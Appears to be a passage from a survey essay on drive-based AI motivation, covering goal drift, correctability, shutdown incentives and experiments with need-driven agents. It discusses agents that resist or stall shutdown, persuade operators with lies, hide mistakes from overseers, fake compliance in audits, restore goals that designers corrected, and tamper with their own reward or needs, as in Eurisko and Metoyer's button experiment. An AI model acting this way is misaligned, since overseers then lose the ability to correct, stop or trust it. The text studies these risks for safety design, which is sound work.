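Designers could avoid this by building a target into F, so that each update pulls the goals back towards it. They could also keep the goals outside the state and require only the urges and modulators to contract. The agent would then settle after a disturbance without losing its goals. Either solution works only while F and the stored goals stay the same, and a system that rewrites itself can change both. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, argues more generally that designers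 must recheck a guarantee after each change to the process that chooses further changes. It describes the existing formal results on goal preservation as conditional and limited to idealised agents. How well goals last through long sequences of updates in systems built on language models remains an open question.

Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not fully connected their scoring rule to MetaMo's guarantee. One obstacle is that a tiny change in the agent's state can change which act scores highest. If empathising scores 0.501 and challenging the user's beliefs scores 0.499, such a change can reverse their order, and the two acts may have quite different consequences. Goertzel's 2024 paper deals with such jumps by considering the probability of picking each act, which can change smoothly even when the choice itself cannot. But the guarantee would then cover only the agent's average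 behaviour.

### A limit on each step

The conversational design adds an outer governor, which moves the agent only part of the way towards each newly computed state x*:

x(t+1) = (1 − α) · x(t) + α · x*

α = α₀ · (1 − individuation) + β₀ · transcendence

For example, suppose α₀ and β₀ are both 0.05, individuation is 0.9 and transcendence is 0.1. Then α = 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, so the agent covers 1% of the remaining distance at each update. This prevents sudden swings, but if x* stays in one place, the agent covers 95% of the distance in 300 updates, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At one update per exchange, a talkative user could reach 300 updates in a few weeks. The governor slows change so that people have time to notice it, but does not limit the total amount of change.

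The overgoals are also among the agent's own goals, at least in CompanionAgent, so goal drift can weaken the limit on further drift. If individuation and transcendence both moved to 0.5, α would rise to 0.05 and the agent would cover 95% of the distance in 59 updates. Designers could prevent this by capping α at a low value that the agent cannot change.

Some upgrades can't be made gradually by blending the old system with the new one. Goertzel imagines Nexus-5, an AGI that guides the world economy and can upgrade its intelligence only all at once, with a 2% risk of destabilising itself. If it waits, it runs a comparable risk that terrorists will destroy it. Goertzel accepts that the present system cannot fully evaluate what it would become.

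### Goals that a system can rebuild

Goertzel's newest proposal, in *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), gives the system a fixed point of reference, which the 2024 stability metagoal lacked. He distinguishes a goal that a system only stores, as a chatbot stores a line in its prompt, from one that it possesses. If someone deletes the statement of a possessed goal, the system reconstructs it from related memories and habits, and the restored goal controls behaviour again. Honest people, for instance, notice deceptions, remember how lies have hurt them and find evasion an effort, so their honesty doesn't depend on a stored sentence about it.

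Goertzel describes a dial that shows how far the system is from holding the goal securely. Damage and self-modification raise the reading, and repair lowers it. Suppose each modification raises it by 0.1 and the repair that follows halves it. The reading never exceeds 0.2. If repair instead removes a fixed 0.08 each time, the reading climbs by 0.02 per cycle and reaches 1 after fifty cycles, although no single step looks alarming. A checkpoint should therefore approve a modification only when the system has recovered enough from earlier ones.

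Engineers could measure this by copying an agent into a sandbox, deleting parts of a goal and timing its recovery. Goertzel says his group can already run such tests on its own agents, but as of July 2026 it had not yet done so. He also points out that repair competes with the system's other processes for attention, so an attacker could destroy a goal by depriving the repair process of attention, without touching the goal itself.

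Representation drift could defeat the scheme less noticeably. A system might rebuild the word "honesty" and its connection to action after its idea of honesty had changed. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes tracking such changes directly with a Goal Drift Index that should stay below a learned threshold through every cycle of self-improvement. But *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no general criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. A military system may depart from its starting goals because it is responding properly to new intelligence or because it has misread its orders.

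A reader of Goertzel's essay raised the same problem with the dial, which measures movement away from the current goal but not whether the movement was justified. If programmers found that a deeply possessed goal was wrong and corrected it, the repair process could treat the correction as damage and restore the old goal.

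## Whether designers can predict, steer and correct these systems

A system that restores its goals after damage may also restore them after designers correct them, so making a motivational system more durable doesn't necessarily make it easier to control. A utility maximiser is a useful comparison for prediction, steering and correction because its motives can be written as one formula.

### Reading the motives and forecasting the behaviour

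Someone who knows a maximiser's utility function knows which outcomes it will try to bring about, but not necessarily how. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will try to win, but few people can predict its moves. Similarly, the programmers of the nanny that maximises pleasure fail to foresee the dopamine drip, even though its utility function is very short.

Explicit needs make it easier to predict what a robot will do in the next few minutes, but predicting its whole afternoon is much harder. Suppose the household robot also has MicroPsi's need for competence, and its selection threshold, which is subtracted from any competing urge, is 0.2 times its competence. It is clearing the table, with an urge for approval of 0.3 and an urge for charge of 0.4. At a competence of 0.6, the threshold is 0.12, so charging counts as 0.28 and the robot carries on. Then it drops a cup and its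 competence falls to 0.4. The threshold falls to 0.08, charging counts as 0.32, and the robot leaves for the dock with the table half cleared. The engineer can see all these numbers on the display, but could have predicted the trip to the dock only by predicting the dropped cup.

Testing every starting state in advance is impractical. MicroPsi's twelve needs, each set to low, medium or high, give 3¹² = 531,441 starting states. The modulators add more because they change gradually and so depend on recent events as well as current needs.

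Learning makes these systems even harder to predict. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, an essay on how built-in drives connect to learned knowledge, describes what the brain learns as a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Some of these patterns must somehow trigger the built-in social instincts. If a robot learned in a similar way, its designers could read its need for approval but could not easily tell what it had learned to treat as approval. For example, if its owner usually whistles before praising it, the robot may start following anything that whistles, such as a kettle.

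OpenCog's goals and cognitive schematics are easier to read because they are stated explicitly. However, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, acknowledge that an agent with an explicit goal system will not necessarily pursue those goals, since other processes may push it in a different direction. They want explicit goals to govern a significant share of the agent's activity and leave the rest "spontaneous". The agent could check a spontaneous action for predicted harm to its goals before carrying it out, but an observer could not tell from a list of goals which spontaneous actions to expect.

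Logs are more useful for explaining behaviour afterwards. In the conversational design by Mikeda and Goertzel, the agent records the abstract act it has chosen and compares its expected and observed effects. An engineer could see, for example, that the agent asked a question because it was uncertain, and that the answer reduced its uncertainty less than expected. But the record of the act doesn't include the wording, so a neutral question and a leading one could both appear in the log as "clarify".

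A network of weak constraints has no such display, since its units may have no readable meaning. Its designers may still be able to predict it from long observation, as people do with a familiar colleague. If a robot has obeyed all 3,000 requests to stop, its designers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests. This holds only for requests like the ones they tested. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed safeguards, object that a system shaped only by reward or simulated evolution may behave well in every test for reasons quite different from a person's, and then behave very differently in a new situation. The objection applies equally to a constraint network whose designers know it only from its behaviour.

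### What one changed weight does

Adjusting a weight in a utility maximiser can change its behaviour abruptly, but its designers can calculate when this will happen. If w is the weight on approval, the household robot's expected utility is 1.02 + 0.76w for clearing the table and 2.7 + 0.4w for charging. These are equal when w is about 4.67. The robot therefore still chooses charging if w is raised from 3 to 4.6, but switches to clearing the table if w is raised to 4.7.

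The drive-based robot also has a tipping point. Its urge for approval is 0.1w this morning and its urge for charge is 0.4, so it clears the table first if the weight w is above 4. Once approval reaches its target, the urge is zero whatever the weight, so a higher weight makes the robot seek approval sooner but doesn't make it seek more in the end. To change how much approval it seeks, designers would have to move the target.

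In MicroPsi, changing the weight of one need can affect how the agent pursues the others. In the 2019 equations, for example, arousal depends on the combined urges and urgencies divided by the largest weight of any need. The hungry agent whose friends were about to leave had a target arousal of 0.24. If its designers double the weight of nurturing to make the agent more caring, that target drops below −0.3, even if nurturing is full and produces no urge. The agent then pursues food and its friends less energetically.

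Resetting a need's weight may not restore the agent's old behaviour, because weights also affect learning. If designers double the weight for a month, the agent forms stronger links to whatever satisfied that need. Resetting the weight immediately returns the urge to its old strength but leaves those stronger links in place.

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, programmers cannot make lasting changes directly to a system's subgoals, because they cannot make lasting changes to its knowledge. Suppose they delete a robot's subgoal of keeping visitors talking. If the robot still has the goal of pleasing people and the belief that talkative visitors are happy, it will derive the subgoal again. This helps when the programmers were wrong about the subgoal, because the system's better knowledge will correct their mistake. When they were right, they have to change the top-level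 goal or give the system lasting evidence. In a system such as NARS, where subgoals can remain after the goals that produced them are gone, even changing the top-level goal may leave the old subgoals in place.

### Why robustness resists repair

In the earlier example, 62 of 100 equal constraints favoured docking, so reversing one by accident made no difference. But if docking is the wrong choice, the designers must reverse 13 of those 62 to change the outcome. With 10,000 constraints in the same proportions, they must reverse 1,201.

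If changing one constraint can never move the result by more than δ, then moving the result by M takes at least M/δ changes. So when a design limits the damage one wrong constraint can do, it also limits how much designers can improve the result by correcting one constraint.

Retraining can get round this by shifting many constraints together, so a consistent course of training could make a hasty robot more careful. But many constraints serve several purposes, so a robot that learns to handle crockery slowly may also respond slowly to a smoke alarm. Anyone who controls what the robot experiences, such as an impatient owner, can also retrain it.

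The trade-off is less severe when accidental and deliberate changes reach the system by different routes. Designers could keep one powerful weight but store it in three copies, and have the robot use the value on which at least two agree. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about 0.03%. The designers can still change the weight with a single command that updates all three copies. Storing copies protects against random damage but not against a designer who enters the wrong value, because the command would write that value to all three.

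Goertzel and Pitt accept a similar trade-off for OpenCog. They recommend embedding each top-level goal in a network of related concepts instead of tying it to a single quantity, such as an energy level that must stay above a threshold. This would give the goal "resilience against removal", because the related concepts could influence the agent in much the same way even after the goal was gone. Designers who deleted a harmful goal would therefore have to find the related concepts too.

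### An operator wants to switch the agent off

An agent with needs for competence, affiliation and legitimacy might be halfway through reorganising a clinic's appointments when its operator tells it to shut down. Each need can give it a reason to stop or to continue. Leaving the job unfinished would frustrate its need for competence, unless it regards an orderly shutdown as a task it can do well. Obeying would serve its need for affiliation by earning the operator's thanks, but patients may beg it to continue. Its need for legitimacy favours stopping if it has internalised the norm of obeying its operator, and continuing if it has promised the patients new appointments.

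The table gives illustrative effects on each need, all with a weight of 1:

| Need | Stop now | Ignore the order and finish | Persuade the operator to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Affiliation | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Legitimacy | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

If the agent can only obey or disobey an order to stop, its social needs lead it to obey. Once it can also persuade the operator to let it continue, it does that instead, because the operator is still pleased. This is harmless if the agent gives an honest reason, such as that a patient would otherwise miss surgery. If it has to lie, and lying changes the effect on legitimacy from +0.1 to −0.1, persuasion still scores 0.3, and the agent would stop at once only if the weight of legitimacy were above about 1.67.

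An agent with a need for affiliation can also replace the operator's approval with other people's. Unless designers specify whose acceptance counts, gratitude from ten patients can make up for one operator's anger. A need for legitimacy has a similar weakness, since an agent that feels bad about disobeying could satisfy the need with an unrelated good deed.

An agent that acts on its urges may not even need to make up for the loss. Suppose the target for both affiliation and legitimacy is 0.7, and the agent starts with affiliation at 1.0 and legitimacy at 0.9. Ignoring the order lowers both to 0.7, so neither produces an urge, while an unmet need for competence still produces an urge to finish. Target levels stop an agent from pursuing approval endlessly, but they also allow a well-liked agent to disobey without falling below them.

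None of these needs is a need to survive, but an agent that plans ahead may value staying on as a means to satisfying them. How much it values this depends on how its designers count time spent switched off. If an agent minimises its total deviation from its targets, and time switched off counts as zero deviation, it has a reason to welcome shutdown and might even misbehave to bring it about. If its needs are instead counted as going increasingly unmet while it is off, it has a reason to resist. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a proposal called calculated indifference, which would make an AGI indifferent to a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware. For an agent that expects a total deviation of 12 if it keeps running and 30 if it is off, designers could subtract 18 from the total for being off, so that both options score 12. The agent would then have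 no reason to prevent the shutdown, but it would also have no reason to keep the off switch working.

In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, the overgoal of individuation covers both self-preservation and respect for safety limits, so an order to shut down puts the two in conflict. Designers who strengthen individuation to make the agent more cautious may also strengthen its drive to preserve itself.

A utility maximiser whose function ignores the operator would resist an order to shut down whenever being off lowers its expected score. One that aims at what its operator meant would comply if it understood the order as sincere. In both cases, designers can at least find the relevant term in the function. In a drive-based agent, compliance depends on the levels of several needs at the moment of the order, and in a constraint network it depends on which side of the network prevails. Sotala and Yampolskiy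 raise this concern about LIDA, an architecture in which small specialised processes form coalitions that compete for attention. Good behaviour in LIDA requires the right coalition to win every time, and major changes to the system could make this hard or impossible to ensure. If the right coalition independently won 99.9% of the time, the chance of a thousand good decisions in a row would be about 37%.

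### When the agent no longer depends on people

Some writers see an agent's self-interest as a way to control it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite J. Storrs Hall's argument that creatures with no interests of their own are difficult to punish, so enlightened self-interest would give others both "a stick and a carrot". Sotala and Yampolskiy object that an agent does better by appearing cooperative and cheating when it can get away with it. Cooperation also mainly benefits parties of similar power. People who feel powerful tend to treat others as objects to manipulate, ignore social norms and feel less compassion for those who suffer. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for AGI*, add that promises and threats would not constrain a superintelligence whose goals people could no longer affect.

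A built-in need for affiliation partly answers this objection, because the agent would want acceptance even if it had no other use for people. But a powerful agent would have more ways to get acceptance, such as flattering people, choosing which of them to deal with, or surrounding itself with artificial admirers. It would still want approval, but it would not have to depend on people who were free to withhold it.

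Carl Shulman's proposal, also in the survey, relies on an agent that is easy to satisfy. It would receive nearly its maximum reward for continuing to get a signal that people could cut if they suspected misbehaviour, so it would gain very little by attacking them. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the agent would then have an incentive to hide anything that might look like misbehaviour. If admitting a mistake carries a 50% chance of losing the signal and hiding it carries only a 5% chance, the agent will hide it. The operator could reverse this incentive by reliably forgiving mistakes that the agent reports, but would then have to tolerate some misbehaviour.

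### Emotions that the agent cannot edit

Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, proposes giving the agent moral emotions that it cannot modify and that can overrule its calculations. He points out that people are prone to greed and addiction, but that guilt and shame, which they cannot switch off, usually save them. He thinks consequences are ultimately what matters, but that an agent must often follow rules instead because nobody can predict consequences reliably.

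His evidence that full self-modification is dangerous comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule soon reached 999, almost the highest rating possible. Lenat's team found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard the team might add, so the team finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. Eurisko also invented a rule to delete all machine-invented rules as terrible, but by luck that rule was among the first to be deleted.

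In the clinic, Waser's proposal would work like a large, fixed penalty. If guilt subtracts 1 from any plan that delays a shutdown, persuading the operator scores −0.5 instead of 0.5, so the agent stops. No amount of praise from patients can offset the penalty. The penalty would also prevent honest warnings about a patient's surgery, unless the design let the agent give its reasons while shutting down.

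The penalty applies only if the agent recognises that it is delaying. An agent that learned to describe its stalling as "completing the shutdown checklist" might feel no guilt, even though its capacity for guilt was unchanged. The human moral sense, which Waser uses as his model, has the same weakness. He notes that people evolved to deceive themselves and that their reasoning, which may itself be deceitful, can override their moral sense. He wants the artificial version to be stronger but leaves much of the design to future work.

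Waser and Yudkowsky disagree about which part of the system to trust. Yudkowsky argues that sealing off the goal system cannot work in the long term, and relies instead on a single supreme goal, Friendliness. Waser replies that relying on one goal is safe only if nobody interferes from outside, the goal contains no contradiction, and it cannot be replaced by accident or malice. Eurisko gives Waser some support, since Lenat's team settled on protected code as the remedy. But a more capable system might, unlike Eurisko, persuade a programmer to remove the protection.

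Waser also proposes an unbreakable emotional rule that no agent should want to be without peers. This would help with correction, since peers could restrain an agent that refused to stop. Goertzel and Pitt likewise suggest a community of AGIs that can inspect one another's thinking, but they accept that the others would be helpless if one member suddenly became far more intelligent and its ethics changed at the same time.

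### Teachers and slow self-improvement

Goertzel and Pitt do not believe anyone can guarantee a friendly AGI, and aim only to improve the odds. They advise against copying human motivation, partly because people given great power without oversight often abuse it. They also trace human empathy to bodily experiences, such as touch in infancy and breathing in time with others, which a robot or a chat program would lack. They prefer stable, explicit top-level goals, including one of understanding the others better, so that the agent can balance conflicting goals instead of swinging between them. At the time, OpenCog's designers had taken their virtual characters' needs from Psi theory and had not chosen them to promote friendliness.

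Human involvement is central to the plan for OpenCog. The agent's goal system would at first favour the approval of a teacher, who would praise or reproach it in realistic situations and explain why. When the agent later began to improve itself, it would do so slowly at first, and it would have a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about the changes. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a related safeguard, the "controlled ascent", in which programmers ask an AI to delay a rapid rise in intelligence while they catch up.

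This gives people time to find mistakes while they can still fix them, which is an advantage over inspecting a finished system. But an agent can earn the teacher's approval, like the operator's, by appearing to behave well. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that an AGI might treat a duty to consult as an obstacle to its goals. It might build a copy of itself without that duty, or come to want the duty removed. They still think such limits could help control less sophisticated systems.

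They rate human-like architecture as less reliable than having an AI learn human values, though possibly easier to build. A small departure from the human pattern might produce values that most people would reject, and some humans already argue for human extinction. Relatively small brain injuries can also greatly change a person's behaviour. Engineers might remove these faults, but a messy architecture makes it hard to keep values intact during upgrades, and a close copy of the brain could lose out to systems that are easier to modify.

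### Auditing the motives

Mikeda and Goertzel want a system's motivational states, actions, confidence estimates and limits on change to remain open to audit, because the system might learn to simulate compliance. They claim that the motivational state in their design is more than the agent's description of itself, because it consists of stored variables that affect which action the agent chooses.

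Engineers could test that claim by changing the variables. Suppose the clinic's agent obeys 95 of 100 orders to stop, and its log lists affiliation and legitimacy as the reasons. The engineers copy the agent, set the weights of both needs to zero and repeat the orders. If the copy obeys far less often, those needs caused at least some of the obedience. If it still obeys 95 times, something else produces the obedience, and the log is a poor basis for predicting when the agent might stop obeying. The test is weaker if the agent can tell that it is a copy being tested. The test may also miss a hidden objective that affects behavior only in rare situations.

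Ordinary auditing has trouble with rare events too. If an agent performs 10,000 acts a day, one of them harmful, and reviewers check 100 at random, they have a 1% chance of finding the harmful act that day. After a hundred days, they have about a 63% chance of having found at least one, but by then the agent has performed a hundred harmful acts. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on the acts that matter most for control, such as responses to a shutdown order or requests to change the agent's own settings. A design with explicit needs and named acts makes these acts easy to pick out, provided the agent labels them correctly.

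## Experiments with drive-based agents

Researchers have run agents with needs in simulated worlds, in computer games and on robots. Most of these experiments test behavioural stability, meaning whether an agent can look after several needs without neglecting any. A study from November 2026 also gives the agent a way to tamper with its own needs.

### Psi agents on an island and in games

Dörner's steam engine moves around an island with 45 places. Dörner and colleagues gave the engine eight actions for moving, one for each compass direction, and five for handling objects: taking, sieving, sucking, hammering and shaking. Some actions work only under certain conditions. For example, going east from a place with a tree and a puddle may succeed only if two tufts of grass also grow there. The program has to learn these rules for itself. Parts of the island resemble a maze in which the engine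 can go round in circles.

The designers can make the island more complicated by attaching conditions to more actions, or harsher by adding dangerous places and removing food. An agent that survives on a harsh island must choose between its motives well enough for that island, but its survival does not show that another method of choosing would have done worse.

Dörner's group also compared the program with people playing the same game. If the program gave up or went exploring at about the same points as people do, that would support Psi theory as an account of human psychology. It would be poor evidence of stability, because people under pressure also become rigid or distracted.

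*Towards motivated agents*, a thesis from Utrecht University, compares several theories of motivation and then implements the one from MicroPsi in a Minecraft agent. It provides a working implementation on which others can run experiments, but it does not measure how stable the agent is.

*Creating and Capturing Artificial Emotions in Autonomous Robots and Software Agents* (Hoffmann, Linden and Vidal, 2021) compares a Psi-based agent with a version without emotions. The agent is an assistant that carries out a user's orders by hiring other programs, which charge different prices and may fail or cheat. It responds to each deal with an emotion, such as excitement when an important job goes unexpectedly well or disdain when a partner performs badly. It stores the emotion and consults it the next time it chooses a partner. In the first experiments, the agent with emotions did better than the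 one without.

Some of the advantage of storing emotions may come from keeping better records. "Excited" indicates that a result was important and better than expected, whereas a conventional assistant would record only that the job succeeded. Researchers could check this by giving the emotionless assistant the same details as plain numbers.

The OpenPsi experiments looked at how an agent's emotions rise and fall. In simulations published in 2012, Cai and colleagues found "hints" of three phases from the psychologist Marc Lewis's theory of emotion. An event triggers a change in the agent's state, the change reinforces itself (self-amplification), and then it levels off (self-stabilisation). In 2013, Cai and colleagues tested their virtual robot in three scenarios in a game world inspired by Minecraft. They found that its emotions fitted the circumstances quite well and observed the same three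 phases.

The modulators could produce this pattern through feedback. A falling rock raises the robot's arousal. The robot then looks at things in less detail and mistakes harmless boulders for loose ones, which raises its arousal further. If each step adds 0.5 · a · (1 − a) to an arousal of a, arousal that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.51 after five steps and 0.95 after ten. The increases grow at first and then shrink as arousal approaches its maximum of 1.

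Self-stabilisation helps keep behaviour stable, since an emotion that kept growing might let one motive dominate. But an agent can stabilise in a state that isn't useful, as the robot in this example does when it settles at almost full arousal, in what amounts to a lasting panic. The three phases also describe the agent's emotions rather than its choice of motive, so they are of little use for measuring flickering, which requires recording what the agent spends its time on.

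### Flickering between motives

In *Flexible latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) simulated the social lives of primates and found that their agents managed competing goals badly. Each simulated animal ate and drank, with equal priority for both needs. When it needed neither food nor drink, it could groom a companion, and when it didn't need to groom either, it explored. Its level for each need fell by 0.1 at every time step, and each step of eating, drinking or grooming raised the relevant level by 1.1. It died if its food or water ran out. Five animals shared a world in which food and drink were as far apart as possible, and each version of the program ran 15 times for 5,000 steps.

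In the simplest version, an animal looks for food when its food level drops below 200 and stops eating once it is back at 200. It soon needs to eat again, so it spends its whole life going back and forth between food and water. A latch makes it keep eating until the level is higher. With a latch of 100, it eats until it reaches 300, which gives it 1,000 steps before it needs food again. MicroPsi's selection threshold has a similar purpose but works by discounting the competing urges.

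Interruptions cause a different problem. An animal at 299 may find that its food has gone, and a strict latch then sends it across the world for one more bite. With a flexible latch, an interrupted animal reconsiders its priorities and counts itself as satisfied if its level is already high enough. The table gives the average number of steps that each animal spent on the useful part of each activity, leaving out searching and travelling:

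| Version | Interruptions | Eating and drinking | Grooming | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latch | 0 | 886 | 0 | 0 |
| Latch of 10 | 0 | 904 | 0 | 0 |
| Latch of 100 | 0 | 992 | 468 | 2,037 |
| Strict latch of 100 | 1 | 1,040 | 468 | 1,119 |
| Strict latch of 100 | 5 | 1,027 | 1 | 0 |
| Flexible latch of 100 | 1 | 991 | 481 | 1,723 |
| Flexible latch of 100 | 5 | 970 | 474 | 1,222 |

The animals without a latch ate and drank nearly as much as the others but did nothing else. With a strict latch, five interruptions had almost the same effect as removing the latch. In the flexible version, Rohlfshagen and Bryson varied how full an interrupted animal had to be before it could move on. The best results came from letting it move on whenever its level was above the original 200, which is also the easiest rule to program.

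The animals in the table had enough reserves to survive. In another experiment, animals began looking for food only at 40 and had a latch of just 5. With two interruptions, those with a strict latch were dead for an average of 4,551 of the 5,000 steps, compared with 861 for those with a flexible latch. Adding a rule that let a critically low need interrupt one of equal rank reduced the flexible-latch average to 417, although the statistical evidence for that improvement was weak. With a single interruption, adding the rule gave slightly worse results than the flexible latch alone.

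Rohlfshagen and Bryson then scattered the resources at random and let them run out and reappear elsewhere. With a latch of 100, the animals explored for 689 steps if the latch was strict and 1,289 if it was flexible. Even a latch of 10 now left some time for grooming and exploring, because food was often close by. The right amount of persistence therefore depends on the environment.

All the versions had the same needs and priorities, so the differences must come from the latch. The results are good evidence that a small addition can stop a drive-based agent from switching rapidly between activities. Even with a flexible latch, however, every interruption adds to the lost time, and more motives mean more interruptions. Rohlfshagen and Bryson therefore advise designers to let only a few high-level motives compete in this way. MicroPsi has twelve needs, so it may be more prone to this problem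 than their animals, which have four activities. In *Posts tagged Emotions and Affect*, Bryson describes a 2018 successor, the Extended Ramp Model, as an attempt to simplify and improve the method.

The same paper discusses Toby Tyrrell, who in the early 1990s compared ways of choosing actions. Tyrrell criticised networks designed by Pattie Maes, in which activation spreads between motives and possible actions until one action wins. He argued that such networks cannot scale up to controlling everything an agent does, because there are too many combinations. Twenty units form 190 pairs that might need a link, but 1,000 units form almost 500,000. This problem may also affect constraint-based designs, which rely on many units influencing one another. Rohlfshagen and Bryson accept the criticism but think that a network of this kind could still choose among a few high-level goals. They also mention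 a proposed remedy that gives the network stable states to settle into, which has much the same effect as a latch.

### Pleasure and survival on a real robot

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, studied the problem in a physical robot, a small humanoid called Nao, at the University of Hertfordshire. The robot walked around an arena two metres square looking for red balls, which counted as food, and green balls, which counted as drink. Its deficits in energy and hydration grew steadily, and each bite reduced a deficit by 10. The robot "died" if either deficit reached 100, which took 3 minutes and 20 seconds if both started at 20 and it found nothing.

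The robot pursued whichever need had the stronger motivation:

motivation = deficit + deficit · α · cue

The cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball, and α determines how much the sight of a ball attracts the robot. Suppose the robot's deficits are 40 for food and 42 for drink, and it sees a red ball with a cue of 1 but no green one. If α is 0.1, its motivation to eat is 44, so it takes a bite. Its food deficit is then 30 and its motivation to eat is 33, so it leaves to look for a drink. If α is 0.6, its motivation to eat is 48 after the first bite, so it takes a second bite before leaving. A high α therefore makes the robot more persistent, but it can draw the robot away from a more urgent need.

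Lewis and Cañamero tested α at fixed values of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6. In a fourth condition, a simulated pleasure hormone controlled α. Each bite released enough hormone to raise α by about 0.16, and the effect halved every 3.3 seconds.

The first experiment used an easy arena, with four balls of each colour in plain view. The robot completed ten runs in each condition and survived the full six minutes every time. On a scale where 100 means death, its average discomfort fell from 49.8 to 33.3 and then 27.1 as the fixed α rose. With the hormone it was 39.7. The hormone also made the robot about as persistent as it was with an α of 0.35, while it chased chance opportunities as rarely as it did with 0.1, a combination that no fixed value produced.

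In a second experiment, a box blocked the view, and the food and drink were in different parts of the arena. With an α of 0.1, the robot nearly always died because it did not eat or drink enough before moving on. It did better with 0.35 but died more often again with 0.6. With the hormone, it died in half the runs. Designers who tuned the robot only in the easy arena would have chosen 0.6, making it more likely to die in the difficult one.

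In a third experiment, the robot released extra hormone whenever it ate or drank, whether or not it needed to. Lewis and Cañamero conclude from the series that even pleasure unrelated to a need can help an agent survive and adapt. The results bear on behavioural stability and on how well designers can predict the effect of a change, since the same setting had such different effects in different arenas. The small number of runs limits the precision of these results. Ten runs without a death are compatible with a true death rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

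Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, studied the choice between charging a battery and completing a task. Their robot used an associative memory, a neural network that links things that have occurred together, to learn quickly about its surroundings. The robot kept its internal state in balance and still completed its tasks.

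### Agents that learn to balance their needs

The simulated animals and robots in these experiments followed their designers' rules for choosing between needs. With deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, an agent can learn how to satisfy its needs without such rules. The reward is usually the reduction in the agent's total deviation from its targets, as Keramati and Gutkin proposed.

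*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* compares two ways of organising such an agent. A monolithic agent learns about all its needs together, while a modular agent consists of sub-agents that each learn to satisfy one need. According to the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these sub-agents compete when the agent chooses its next action. Both agents had to keep a set of bodily variables in balance in various simulated environments, and the modular agents satisfied their needs much better overall. In a simple grid world with several overlapping resources, they also explored well without special encouragement, reached a balance sooner and maintained it better after the distribution of resources changed.

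This result does not necessarily contradict the argument that a committee of sub-agents does better by merging into a single utility maximiser. That argument concerns agents that already know how to get what they want, whereas these agents were still learning. It may be easier to learn four simple tasks separately than one complicated task, even if a single decision-maker would do better once it had mastered all four. The experiment fairly tests whether dividing up motivation helps an agent satisfy its needs, but it does not compare needs with other kinds of goal, since both agents had the same needs and learned by maximising reward.

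In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether needs with limited rewards protect an agent from exploiting its own reward system. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world, and its reward for reaching the goal was larger the faster it got there. It also had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Some runs added a button that reset all three needs to zero, as if a household robot could set its battery gauge to "full" without charging.

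The needs started at 0.5 each. Metoyer defined the drive as the sum of their squares, so it began at 0.75, and the agent earned a reward whenever the drive fell. Pressing the button immediately therefore earned 0.75. The needs then grew again, which reduced the agent's total reward, and another press could at most recover that loss. An agent that never reached the goal could not earn more than 0.75 in total, however often it pressed. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, the typical length of the shortest route, earned about 0.98 by itself. The best plan was to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts, and a plan of this kind earned at least 1.46 on all of them.

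The agents did not learn this plan. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably reached the goal, compared with only 2 of 80 with the button. In a second task, with a locked door and a ball to collect, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none of 20 did with it. The failed agents chose their actions almost at random. This may have worked well enough for them, because an agent that picks at random among seven actions presses the button about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs low.

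In one setting of the key-and-door task, 11 of 20 agents learned to reach the goal from the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 did when they also had needs that they could satisfy by pressing a button. A penalty of 0.1 for each press solved the problem in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 agents succeeded.

Some agents without a button fell into a loop of picking up the key, dropping it and picking it up again to relieve the same need. Metoyer examined nine of these agents, trained with needs that grew quickly. While they relieved one need, the other two rose to their maximum, and their average total reward was −0.94. Reaching the goal would have earned them at least 0.97. The agents learned the loop even though the reward counted rises and falls in a need equally, which removes any overall gain from repeating it. The loop persisted in the key-and-door task but appeared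 only briefly in the other task.

These results bear on robustness to error, since adding a single action ruined an otherwise successful design. They also show that limiting rewards does not protect an agent whose learning method is poor at finding the best plan. A more capable agent might avoid this failure by pressing the button once and going on to the goal, as the reward favours. MicroPsi's rule that cognition cannot alter needs directly would also have prevented the tampering, unless the agent found a way round it. Metoyer wrote down the predictions for each round before running its tests, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were unsupported, which makes selective reporting less of a worry.

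### Language models with desires

*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes D2A, a language-model agent that carries out everyday activities in a simulated world described in text. Its eleven desires cover areas such as self-care, social contact and personal fulfilment. At each step, the language model assesses how satisfied the desires are, suggests several activities and picks the one that suits them best. An agent that has eaten and slept but seen nobody all day might phone a friend.

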